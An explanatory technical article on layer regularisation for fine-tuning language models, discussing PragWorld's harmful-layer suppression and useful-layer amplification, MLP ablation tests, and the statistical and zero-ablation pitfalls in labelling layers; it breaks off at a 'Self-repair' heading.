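# Layer regularisation in fine-tuning language models: amplifying useful layers or suppressing harmful ones

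## The problem and the parts of the model involved

Layer regularisation is a way of fine-tuning a language model that adds a term to the training objective to either damp the layers that harm performance or strengthen the ones that help. A model such as Meta's Llama is a stack of layers, each of which makes its own change to the computation. Switching off a layer can lower the model's accuracy on a task, but switching off certain layers raises it, which suggests that those layers were interfering with the task.

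*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) introduced both versions and a benchmark of short conversations and yes/no questions for testing them. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on AI. Nearly all the direct evidence on the two methods comes from this paper.

### What a layer adds to the residual stream

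A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through the layers in order, and each layer adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but makes what each layer adds available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it.

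In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, for instance from a name to a later "he". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) then works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, note that MLPs often transform information already in the stream or retrieve stored facts. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the arithmetic of layer l is

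x_l = x_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

where x_(l−1) is the stream as it enters the layer and x_l the stream as it leaves. The attention part takes x_(l−1) as its input. The MLP takes the stream with the attention output already added.

Suppose a token's vector has only two entries and enters the layer as (1.0, 0.0). Attention adds (0.5, 0.2) and the MLP adds (−0.1, 0.4), so the vector leaves as (1.4, 0.6). If the MLP's output were set to zero, the vector would leave as (1.5, 0.2).

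Because every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts. The model converts this final vector into a probability for each possible next token, and its answer to a yes/no question is whichever of "yes" and "no" gets the higher probability. This structure makes it easy to remove one part and see how the answer is affected. The result is harder to interpret, because every later layer then computes its output from a sum that lacks the removed part's output.

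### Fine-tuning, LoRA and regularisation terms

A language model learns most of its abilities in pre-training, by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. For each example, a loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights (the numbers in the network that training can change) to reduce that loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For example, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

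Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which keeps an original weight matrix W0 fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The model then computes with W0 + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 8 B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

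In their experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, not the MLPs. For PragWorld, Vashistha and colleagues used rank 8 and put the trainable additions on the MLP matrices as well. Including the MLPs matters here because both of their layer methods act on MLP outputs.

A regularisation term is an extra quantity that the designer adds to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × extra term

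The best-known example is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme values and often helps a model on unseen data. The number λ sets how much the extra term counts relative to the task loss. When λ is close to zero, the term hardly matters, and when λ is large, training sacrifices accuracy on the examples to reduce the term. In layer regularisation, the extra term depends on what chosen layers output while the model processes an example. Earlier layers also affect it, because they contribute to the stream that the chosen layers take as input. Layers after the last chosen one affect the total only through the task loss.

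### High scores that rest on shortcuts

Layer regularisation is needed because a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee that the model has learned the task. Often there is an easier way to lower the loss. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a correlation in the training data that may not hold when the model is in use. In the paper's example, a model has to predict people's occupations from short biographies. If most nurses in the training set are women, the model can use pronouns as a clue, and it then does worse on a dataset where most nurses are not women.

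Ordinary test sets tend to miss this because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental patterns. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence does follow. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use this example to explain how a crude rule can score well. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) cites another example, in which models scored well above chance on SNLI and a similar dataset when they saw only the second sentence of each pair. Negation words were a strong sign of contradiction.

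Changing one word can expose a model that relies on the general look of a text. Such a model may give the same answer after "didn't" becomes "did", even though the right answer has flipped. Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits like this to ten datasets, and model performance fell by as much as 25%. They also measured contrast consistency, which credits a model for a cluster of near-identical examples only if it gets every one right.

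The weakness persists in models newer than those of 2020. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across all rewordings for only 60.3% of them. The largest drops came from rewordings that add or move a negation. However, o4-mini, a model built to reason before it answers, reached 96.9% on the same consistency measure.

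### PragWorld and robust accuracy

In PragWorld, Vashistha and colleagues made seven kinds of small edit to conversations from two older datasets, GRICE and CICERO. GRICE's generated dialogues are mostly about who left which objects in which room, while CICERO has more natural exchanges, such as a patient talking to a doctor.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | "didn't" becomes "did" |
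| Variable substitution | "oranges" takes the place of "watermelons" |
| Variable swap | "oranges" and "watermelons" trade places |
| Quantity change | "two" becomes "three" |
| Quantifier change | "all" becomes "some" |
| Logical connective change | "and" becomes "or" |
| Inconsistent data | a birthday cake now changes colour when someone claps |

In the benchmark, "some" means "some but not all", and "or" means "one or the other but not both". People usually use the words this way, but a strictly logical reading would give different answers to a few of the questions.

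The benchmark has two splits. For the manual split, the team altered 77 seed conversations by hand to get 500 examples, and a second author checked each one. For the synthetic split, GPT-4 wrote new conversations modelled on 104 seeds, and simple algorithms altered them. The questions came from templates and people annotated the answers, which gave 2,114 examples. The synthetic split is narrower because it contains no negations or inconsistent data, and its GRICE-style half has none of the manual split's questions about what a speaker knows or is sure of.

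One of the GRICE seeds shows how the scoring works. In a conversation about where things are, one person asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other replies that he didn't. A little later, the second person adds that there are two strawberries in the backyard. The answer to the question "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" is therefore no. Changing "didn't" to "did" makes the answer yes, but changing "two" strawberries to "three" in the original dialogue leaves the answer as no.

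These three versions form a group, and the correct answers are no, yes and no. A model that always answers "no" scores two out of three on ordinary accuracy but zero on robust accuracy, which counts a group only if the model is right on the original and all its altered versions.

Robust accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy by construction, because one wrong answer makes the whole group count as wrong. A model that always gives the same answer can still score above zero, because in some groups the right answer never changes. On the manual split, Llama-3.2-3B got 98.65% of the "no" questions right but only 16.97% of the "yes" questions, which is close to answering "no" to everything. Its robust accuracy was still 20.41%.

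### Scores before any layer method

Vashistha and colleagues first ran the models unmodified. They then fine-tuned them with LoRA on the synthetic split, treating all layers alike, and tested them on the manual split. The results for three of the models, in per cent, were as follows.

| | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, base | 48.98 | 48.98 | 37.76 |
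| Robust accuracy, fine-tuned | 52.04 | 59.18 | 55.10 |
| Accuracy on originals, base | 78.57 | 74.49 | 68.37 |
| Accuracy on altered versions, base | 74.13 | 72.14 | 69.40 |
| Accuracy on "yes" questions, base | 66.06 | 54.87 | 47.65 |
| Accuracy on "yes" questions, fine-tuned | 70.76 | 79.06 | 70.04 |
| Accuracy on "no" questions, base | 86.10 | 94.62 | 95.96 |
| Accuracy on "no" questions, fine-tuned | 86.55 | 84.30 | 91.03 |

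These are small models from 2024, with 3.8, 8 and 7 billion parameters. They serve as test beds because their weights are public, so a researcher can switch layers off, and because two graphics cards were enough to fine-tune them. Their scores are little guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do on the same questions. Within the 2024 generation, greater size helped only somewhat. The best larger model the team tried, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 61.22% without fine-tuning, barely more than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

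The robust scores are all multiples of 1/98, which means that the manual split has 98 groups. Fine-tuning raised the number of groups answered correctly from 48 to 51 for Phi, from 48 to 58 for Llama and from 37 to 54 for Qwen. Phi's gain is too small to be good evidence of improvement. Even if the fine-tuned model still got every group right that the base model did, three gains and no losses would give p = 0.25 on a two-sided sign test. Qwen's gain of 17 groups is much harder to attribute to chance.

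The base scores also don't quite fit the simple explanation that the models rely on shortcuts. If they failed mainly because edits made those shortcuts misleading, they should do clearly worse on altered conversations than on originals. But Phi loses only about four points and Llama about two, while Qwen does slightly better on the altered ones. The models also don't seem to default to the original answer, since all three do about as well or better on alterations that change the answer as on those that don't. Robust accuracy here mostly reflects how unreliable the models are from one version of a conversation to the next.

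A good part of that looks like a tendency to answer "no". Before fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen got about 95% of the "no" questions right and roughly half of the "yes" questions. GPT-3.5, which the team also tested, shows this tendency most clearly. On questions about whether a speaker is sure of something, it got all 33 "no" questions right and none of the 57 "yes" questions.

Fine-tuning reduced this imbalance, and the two models with the large robust gains are also the two whose "yes" accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker bias towards one answer, without any better reading of the conversation. Models often favour particular answers whatever the input, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* cites earlier work that removed this preference by recentring the answer scores, with no training. The PragWorld results don't include this easy check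 as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain recentring would have matched.

Forgetting the conversation seems to be a smaller part of the problem. When Vashistha and colleagues asked 364 plain questions about the people and objects mentioned, the base Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% correctly and the other two models about 80%. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that even smaller models can follow people and things through a natural story.

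The way a model does this may still be fragile. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied problems in which objects are placed, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information all at once at the last token, when the question had become clear, instead of updating the state of the world step by step. For removals, the models relied on a crude suppression signal, and the team used its workings to predict mistakes that they then made.

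This kind of fault sits in particular parts of the network, but plain fine-tuning adjusts all the layers towards the right answers, regardless of which ones cause the errors. Vashistha and colleagues suspected that certain layers carry misleading signals and proposed two remedies. Harmful Layer Suppression (HLS) fine-tunes the model with an added penalty on the size of the MLP outputs of layers that lower accuracy. Useful Layer Amplification (ULA) adds a loss that trains small classifiers to predict the right answer from the MLP outputs of layers that raise accuracy. "Harmful" here means lowering accuracy on the task and doesn't refer to dangerous or offensive content.

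## Testing which layers help and which hurt

To identify which layers to weaken and which to strengthen during training, Vashistha and colleagues switched off the MLP in one layer at a time and checked how the model's accuracy changed. They also used direct effect patching, which traces the effect of an altered word through the layers.

### Switching off one MLP at a time

The first test, MLP zero-out ablation, has four steps.

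1. Run the unmodified model on every question. The share of correct answers is A_0.
2. Pick a layer l and set the output of its MLP to zero, leaving its attention part and all the other layers alone.
3. Run the same questions again. The share of correct answers is now A_l.
4. Restore the MLP and move on to the next layer.

Layer l is useful if removing its MLP lowers accuracy (A_l < A_0) and harmful if removing it raises accuracy (A_l > A_0). For example, if the unmodified model gets 75% of the questions right, a layer is useful if accuracy drops to 71% without its MLP and harmful if it rises to 77%. For a model with 32 layers, the test takes no training and 33 runs through the questions, one with the unmodified model and one for each layer.

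*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same operation as a gate, a number ξ that multiplies the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream:

x_l = x_(l−1) + attention output + ξ × MLP output

The model works normally when ξ is 1, and the MLP is off when ξ is 0. No weights change, so setting ξ back to 1 restores the layer. Later layers take the changed stream as input, so A_l includes the MLP's effect on those layers as well as what it adds directly in favour of "yes" or "no". An MLP can therefore count as useful solely because a later layer depends on it.

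Vashistha and colleagues adapted the test from Geva and colleagues (2023), who zeroed the MLPs of ten consecutive layers at a single token. The PragWorld version zeroes one layer at a time but across many tokens, so each layer gets its own score.

That score is based on ordinary accuracy, although the aim is to raise robust accuracy. It also doesn't show why removing an MLP helps. The MLP may have added misleading information about the conversation, or it may just have made the model more likely to answer "no". The unmodified Phi-3.5-mini does better on "no" questions than on "yes" questions, so making it slightly more likely to answer "yes" could be enough to raise its accuracy.

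### The labels for Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B

Vashistha and colleagues name the following layers, counting from 0.

| Model | Useful layers | Harmful layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2, 9, 16 | 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17, 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 3, 13 | 5, 15, 19, 20 |

These lists are probably incomplete. Under the definition, a layer gets a label if switching it off changes the number of correct answers by even one. Phi-3.5-mini has 32 layers, so its lists are complete only if switching off any one of the 22 unlisted layers leaves the score unchanged. The team more likely named the layers whose effect stood out on a graph. For Qwen2.5-7B, the named layers are the ones the team went on to use in training. Because a change of one answer is enough for a label, some labels may also be due to sampling error.

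A layer that is useful in one model can be harmful in another. Layer 13, for example, is harmful in Phi-3.5-mini but useful in Qwen2.5-7B. Useful and harmful layers aren't neatly grouped by depth either, since Phi's layer 16 is useful and its layer 17 is harmful. Anyone applying layer regularisation to a new model therefore has to repeat the test.

Across the types of alteration, Phi's harmful layers had the largest effect on conversations with a changed logical connective, such as "and" becoming "or", and the smallest effect on those with swapped variables.

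After plain fine-tuning, with no layer term in the loss, the harmful layers had less effect on how Phi handled both kinds of alteration. For logical connectives, switching off early layers made less difference than before, and switching off the final layers now lowered accuracy. The final layers also became useful for variable swaps. A layer's label as useful or harmful therefore applies to a model at one point in its training, and plain fine-tuning can weaken or reverse it. Plain fine-tuning is an important baseline for any method that targets harmful layers, because it may remove part of the problem on its own.

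### Following an alteration through the layers

Direct effect patching needs two versions of a conversation with different answers. In the example about Noah and the oranges, the answer is no for the original and yes for the altered version. The test has three runs:

1. Run the model on the original conversation and record the probability of "yes", the answer that is right for the altered version.
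2. Run it on the altered conversation and save the residual stream at layer l.
3. Run the original conversation again, but replace the stream at layer l with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.

The direct effect at layer l is the change in probability that the replacement causes:

DE_l = P(altered answer | original conversation, stream at layer l from the altered run) − P(altered answer | original conversation)

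The replacement covers only the "aligned" tokens, those that match between the two versions, so the changed word keeps its own vector. But by layer l, attention has already moved information from the changed word to later tokens, so the copied vectors can still contain the effect of the change.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 on the original conversation and 0.90 on the altered one. If copying the stream at layer 16 raises the 0.10 to 0.15, the direct effect is 0.05. If copying it at layer 17 raises the 0.10 to 0.80, the direct effect is 0.70. A jump like this means that the vectors copied at layer 17 contain enough information to change the answer, while those copied at layer 16 either lack that information or hold it in a form that later layers can't use.

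Vashistha and colleagues found a jump between exactly these layers in the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, on a conversation that it answered correctly in both versions. The jump came between layers 14 and 15 on a second conversation and after layer 5 on a third. Because the location varied across all three examples, a single curve is weak evidence of where the model generally handles alterations. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, confidence in the altered answer rose suddenly at layer 5 and fell sharply between layers 15 and 16, both before and after fine-tuning.

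The choice of tokens to copy can also affect such curves. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) used a similar test to study how models that process speech respond to tone of voice. Copying the vector at the answer position shifted the answer in the expected direction in a late layer but had almost no effect in an early layer. Copying all positions at once gave less consistent results and could shift the answer the opposite way. The PragWorld test copies many positions together, so a drop like Llama's could come from mixing copied and original vectors.

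Direct effect patching measures how far the model moves towards the altered answer, not whether a layer raises or lowers accuracy overall, so it doesn't sort layers into useful and harmful. It also tests layers together rather than one at a time, because the stream at layer 17 is the sum of everything added up to that point. Vashistha and colleagues describe it as isolating a single layer's update, but only the difference between neighbouring layers does that. In the first Phi example, that difference points to layer 17, which the ablation test labelled harmful. The two findings are compatible, since a layer can pass on the alteration in one conversation and still cause errors in others.

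The test also leaves out many of the failures that PragWorld is meant to expose. The team kept only pairs in which the model answered the altered version correctly and gave the opposite answer for the original version. This excluded pairs in which the model missed the change and gave the same answer to both.

### Task-interfering layers in vision-language models

*Do All Individual Layers Help?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found layers that lower accuracy, but in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model processes them together with the text. The team left the encoder unchanged and zeroed the weights of the attention part in one layer of the language model at a time.

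Liu and colleagues first tested LLaVA-Next, whose language model is the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, on MMMU, a collection of exam-style questions with images. For 54.1% of the tasks, zeroing a single layer raised accuracy by more than 5%. The same was true for 75.6% of the tasks with Qwen-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters. They call these layers task-interfering layers. *TELL-TALE* (2025) similarly reports that selectively removing whole layers from a language model can preserve or even improve its accuracy on a task.

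These percentages probably overstate how common real interference is. A task counts if any one of the model's 32 layers passes the 5% mark, and with that many layers tested, some will pass by luck.

To check that the effect didn't depend on zeroing, Liu and colleagues also set every attention weight in a layer to the same small value, which reduces attention to plain averaging. Accuracy under the two treatments was strongly correlated across tasks and layers. But Liu and colleagues correlated the raw accuracies, not the changes from the unmodified model. Easy tasks score higher than hard ones under either treatment, so the correlation could be strong even if the two treatments identified different layers as interfering.

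Their next step was to describe each task by its full pattern of gains and losses. For a model with L layers, the task-layer interaction vector has L entries, and entry i is

v_i = accuracy with layer i zeroed − accuracy of the unmodified model

This is the same quantity as A_l − A_0, except that the test here removes attention. A positive entry therefore corresponds to a harmful layer in PragWorld's terms. Two tasks with similar vectors are helped and hurt by the same layers.

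Liu and colleagues grouped nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks by the correlation between these vectors. One of the seven groups consists mostly of quantitative tasks, such as arithmetic, algebra, geometry and word problems. Another contains physics, chemistry and astronomy. The groups don't divide neatly by subject, however, since the quantitative one also includes a task about cities and one about informational texts.

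If related tasks do share interfering layers, a layer that harms one task may well harm similar tasks too, though it may help unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that interference arises because pre-training makes each layer work well on average over many kinds of text, which leaves it poorly suited to some tasks. They haven't tested this explanation directly. The pattern of interfering layers also differed between models on the same task, as the two sets of PragWorld labels do.

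### Choosing a layer from a few examples

Showing that disabling some layer improves a score is easier than choosing that layer in advance. Liu and colleagues used TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout) to test whether a layer chosen on one set of questions also helps on another. TaLo takes 10, 15 or 20 labelled examples of a task, zeroes the attention in each layer in turn and selects the layer where this helps most. If there is a tie or no layer helps, it adds a few more examples and tries again. It then keeps that layer's attention at zero for all the remaining questions, without training the model.

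The table gives the average change in accuracy on the held-out questions over ten tasks, in percentage points.

| Examples used to choose the layer | LLaVA-Next | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.91 | +1.67 |
| 15 | +5.36 | +1.39 |
| 20 | +2.74 | −0.34 |

The gains are fairly broad for LLaVA-Next, which improved on all ten tasks with 10 or 15 examples, but much less convincing for Qwen-VL. With 15 examples, Qwen-VL improved on five tasks and got worse on five. Its average change was positive only because it gained 16.6 points on a task about maps, while the other nine tasks lost 0.3 points on average. With 20 examples, it improved on only two tasks, got worse on five and stayed the same on three.

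Some of the largest gains also come from tests with very few questions. The scores on the maps task are multiples of 1/42, so the task had about 42 questions and the 16.6-point gain came from seven more correct answers. LLaVA-Next's best result, a gain of 10.4 points in physical geography, came from three more correct answers out of 29.

Both models did worst with 20 examples, even though more examples should make it easier to pick the right layer, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. But when the team repeated the selection 50 times with resampled examples for two of the tasks, they kept getting the same few layers. A third model, InternVL2-26B, also gained an average of 3.16 points over eight tasks with 10 examples and 2.43 with 15.

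Liu and colleagues concentrated on tasks where the model did poorly, and they left out those where zeroing any layer lowered accuracy. This selection is reasonable for showing that interfering layers exist, but it means a user can't predict results on a new task from the averages.

TaLo scored higher than LoRA fine-tuning on the same few examples. In mathematics, LLaVA-Next averaged 30.50% unchanged, 32.15% after LoRA fine-tuning and 33.34% with TaLo. In a second task, which tests reasoning about objects in an image, the three scores were 54.04%, 55.60% and 58.30%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having so few examples puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. PragWorld had 2,114 training examples, so the same ranking may not hold there.

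The team also tried switching off a second layer along with the one that helped most when switched off. For many tasks this added little or no improvement, and for some they found no second layer worth switching off. The gains from suppressing individual harmful layers may therefore not add up when a regulariser acts on several at once.

### Removing attention or removing the MLP

Liu and colleagues removed attention because zeroing the MLP of even one layer could make performance collapse and often made the model produce incoherent text. PragWorld's labels come from this same kind of MLP removal, which raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy in seven of the cases.

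A more detailed test by Liu and colleagues narrows the disagreement. The collapse happened only when they zeroed the MLP in an early layer or the last one. When they zeroed it in most of the middle layers, the model kept working, but accuracy didn't rise significantly. PragWorld still conflicts with these results because it reports gains in middle layers, where Liu and colleagues found no significant ones, and labels layer 31, the last layer of Phi-3.5-mini, as harmful.

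Removing an early MLP can severely damage a model. In many models, the MLP of one early layer gives one token, usually the first, a vector far larger than those of the other tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced these massive activations to their source in ten models. The residual stream carries them through the later layers, where much of the attention goes to this one token. When Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed only the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama-3-8B, attention stopped concentrating on that token throughout the model. LLaVA-Next uses Llama-3-8B as its language model, so zeroing an early MLP there disturbs far more than one layer.

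Individual weights can matter just as much. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed three MLP weights in Llama-3-8B, and its score on a four-choice science test fell from 80.8% to 25.1%, chance level. In Phi-3-mini, a close relative of Phi-3.5-mini, zeroing six weights cut the score from 81.9% to 34.3%. Switching off an entire MLP also removes the effect of any such weights inside it.

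The position of these critical parts could explain why some layers are safe to remove and others aren't. Shi and colleagues place the source of the massive activations in Phi-3-mini at layer 2, which is one of the three layers PragWorld labels useful in Phi-3.5-mini. The match may be a coincidence, because in Qwen2.5-7B they place the source at layer 4, which isn't on PragWorld's list of useful layers.

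Critical parts may also be spread over several layers, so a model can keep working after one MLP is removed. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys the ability to produce language. The set had 13 neurons in Phi-3.5-mini and 10 in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of these neurons were in MLPs near the start and end of the model. The damage depended on removing the whole set. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking all four critical neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18 to about 1.6 million, but masking any three left it at 25 or below.

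This helps explain how Phi could keep working after losing a single MLP, but not why its accuracy should improve without the last one. The scoring method may be part of the reason. PragWorld's test only requires the model to give the right one of two words a higher probability than the other, which it can do even if it can no longer write a sensible sentence. Subramanian and colleagues saw a milder version of this in OLMo-7B. Zeroing two weights raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but lowered its score on the four-choice test only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues took the model's choice from its generated text, so incoherent output would count as a wrong answer.

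Even so, Phi must still have been using what the speakers said after a harmful layer was switched off. A model that always gave the same answer would score at most 55% on either split of PragWorld. The unmodified Phi scores 75% on the manual split and 81% on the synthetic one, and switching off the layer raised its accuracy.

A difference in thresholds may explain the gains in the middle layers. PragWorld counts any increase in accuracy, while Liu and colleagues looked for significant ones, so a rise of half a point would make a layer harmful only by PragWorld's standard. Liu and colleagues' results therefore support the general idea that a layer can interfere with a task, but not PragWorld's specific labels, which concern the part of the layer where they saw no clear gains. A direct comparison would zero the attention and the MLP separately in each layer of Phi-3.5-mini, on the same questions,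 and score both the yes/no probabilities and the generated answers. Scaling the outputs up and down, as researchers have done for refusal, would also test whether amplifying a layer has the opposite effect to suppressing it.

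## When the layer labels mislead

Training acts on the labelled layers, so a wrong label can cause it to suppress a useful layer or leave a harmful one alone. Labels can be wrong by chance, or because the test replaces a layer's output with zeros. Later layers may also compensate for the missing layer and hide its importance. Even a correctly labelled layer may be a poor place to intervene, and its label may become outdated as the model trains.

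### Chance

Vashistha and colleagues label layers without requiring a minimum change in accuracy, so their labels also cover layers that make no difference on average.

Suppose that removing a neutral layer's MLP changes 20 of 500 answers, and that each change is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. If k of the changes are corrections, the number of right answers changes by

k − (20 − k) = 2k − 20

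Here k behaves like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. The net change averages zero, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions (0.9 percentage points). It is zero only when k is 10, which happens 17.6% of the time. That leaves a 41.2% chance that the layer looks harmful and the same chance that it looks useful. In a model with 32 such layers, the rule would label about 13 harmful and 13 useful by chance.

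Adding questions doesn't solve this. PragWorld's two splits have 2,614 questions in total, so about 104 answers would change at the same rate. The standard deviation would shrink to 0.4 points, but exact ties would also become rarer, so the rule would label about 15 of the 32 neutral layers harmful.

A paired test is a better rule. It counts only the answers that changed and checks whether the split between gains and losses is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce. With 20 changed answers, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a split of at least 15 to 5, a gain or loss of two points. Both runs use the same questions, so treating them as independent samples would put the standard deviation of the difference at 2.7 points for a model with 75% accuracy, which is three times too high and would hide real effects.

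Testing 32 layers makes false alarms likely even with this rule. If the layers' results were independent, at least one neutral layer would pass about three times in four. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 18 changes against 2, or 3.2 points. This may be too strict to detect small but real effects. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false labels among the labels given, is less strict.

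The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but PragWorld's 500 manual questions come from only 77 seed conversations. If the 20 changes came in five groups of four that always moved together, the standard deviation would double to 8.9 questions. A safer test adds up the net change within each conversation and treats each total as one observation.

Choosing the layers with the largest gains adds another bias. Among 32 neutral layers like the one above, the largest gain would average about nine questions, or nearly two points, by chance alone, and it would vanish on new questions. Labelling therefore needs its own data. Vashistha and colleagues define the labels by accuracy on the "entire dataset" and don't describe a separate labelling set. If that dataset included the manual split, they chose the layers partly on the test questions. A cleaner design would use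 different conversations for labelling, training and testing, and keep all versions of a conversation in the same set.

Liu and colleagues tested TaLo, their method of switching off one attention layer, on questions they had not used to choose the layer. In two of the six task categories in the MMStar benchmark, switching off the layer chosen using ten examples lowered accuracy on these held-out questions, by 2.9 and 3.8 points.

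### Artefacts of zeroing

A change that is too large to be chance may still come from the zeros. During training, later layers adapted to a residual stream that contained this MLP's output, and they may never have met an output of exactly zero. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Researchers use several replacements:

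| Ablation | What replaces the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average output over a set of reference texts |
| Resampled | The output on another, randomly chosen text |
| Optimal | The fixed vector that changes the model's predictions least |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Suppose an MLP writes 5.2 in some direction of the residual stream when the right answer is yes and 4.8 when it is no. Only the difference of 0.4 carries information about the answer. Mean ablation replaces both values with their average, 5.0, which removes only that difference. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5.0, which later layers may depend on.

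Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's output: the loss of information, which they call "deletion", and the misleading effect of the replacement, which they call "spoofing". They measured both in GPT-2-small, on sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP, zeroing changed the model's predictions nine times as much as optimal ablation did, resampling 5.6 times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. All four methods remove the same information, so the excess is due to spoofing. A layer can therefore look useful just because zeros disrupt the layers after it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a practical consequence, which is that a cut-down model had to keep more of its parts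 to perform well when zeros replaced the rest.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter unusually much for GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method for small sets of units in several models. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 for Phi, Llama and three others, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often further from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for maths word problems lowered performance by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation.

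These results are reassuring for PragWorld's labels, but they come from individual units and heads, not whole MLPs. The early MLP that produces massive activations is a likely exception, since its output at the first token is far from zero. Mean ablation should use a separate average for that token, because an average over all positions would also remove most of the large value.

Removing almost any component does some damage, so a random control is also useful. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on the same maths problems by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.9%, compared with 5.8% for random units.

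Zeroing can also make a helpful part look harmful. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. They describe any replacement value v by its dose,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between a neuron's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the other statement minus its output on the present one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps in the output from the other statement.

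Suppose that a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. Relative to the midpoint of 2, its signal is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero makes the signal −2 on both. This reverses and doubles the signal on the true statement (a dose of −2) and doubles it on the false statement (a dose of +2), so both are pushed towards "false". If the model outputs "true" too often, accuracy may rise, and the neuron would look harmful even though it distinguishes the two statements correctly.

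Resampling uses only outputs that the layer really produces, but combining them with the rest of the stream may still create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle of radius 1 that contains all the model's natural states. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They show that such a state can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and can even produce the expected answer through them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks provide no ground truth for telling when this has happened.

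The practical check is to repeat the labelling with the layer's output replaced by zeros, by its mean and by resampled values, and to trust only the labels that agree. The choice of replacement can change the result. LLaVA-Next gained 3.8 points on a task about reasoning over objects in an image when Liu and colleagues zeroed the attention weights of the chosen layer, but lost 2.8 when they set the weights to a uniform value. They chose the layer separately for each method, using ten examples, so part of the gap may be noise.

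### Self-repair

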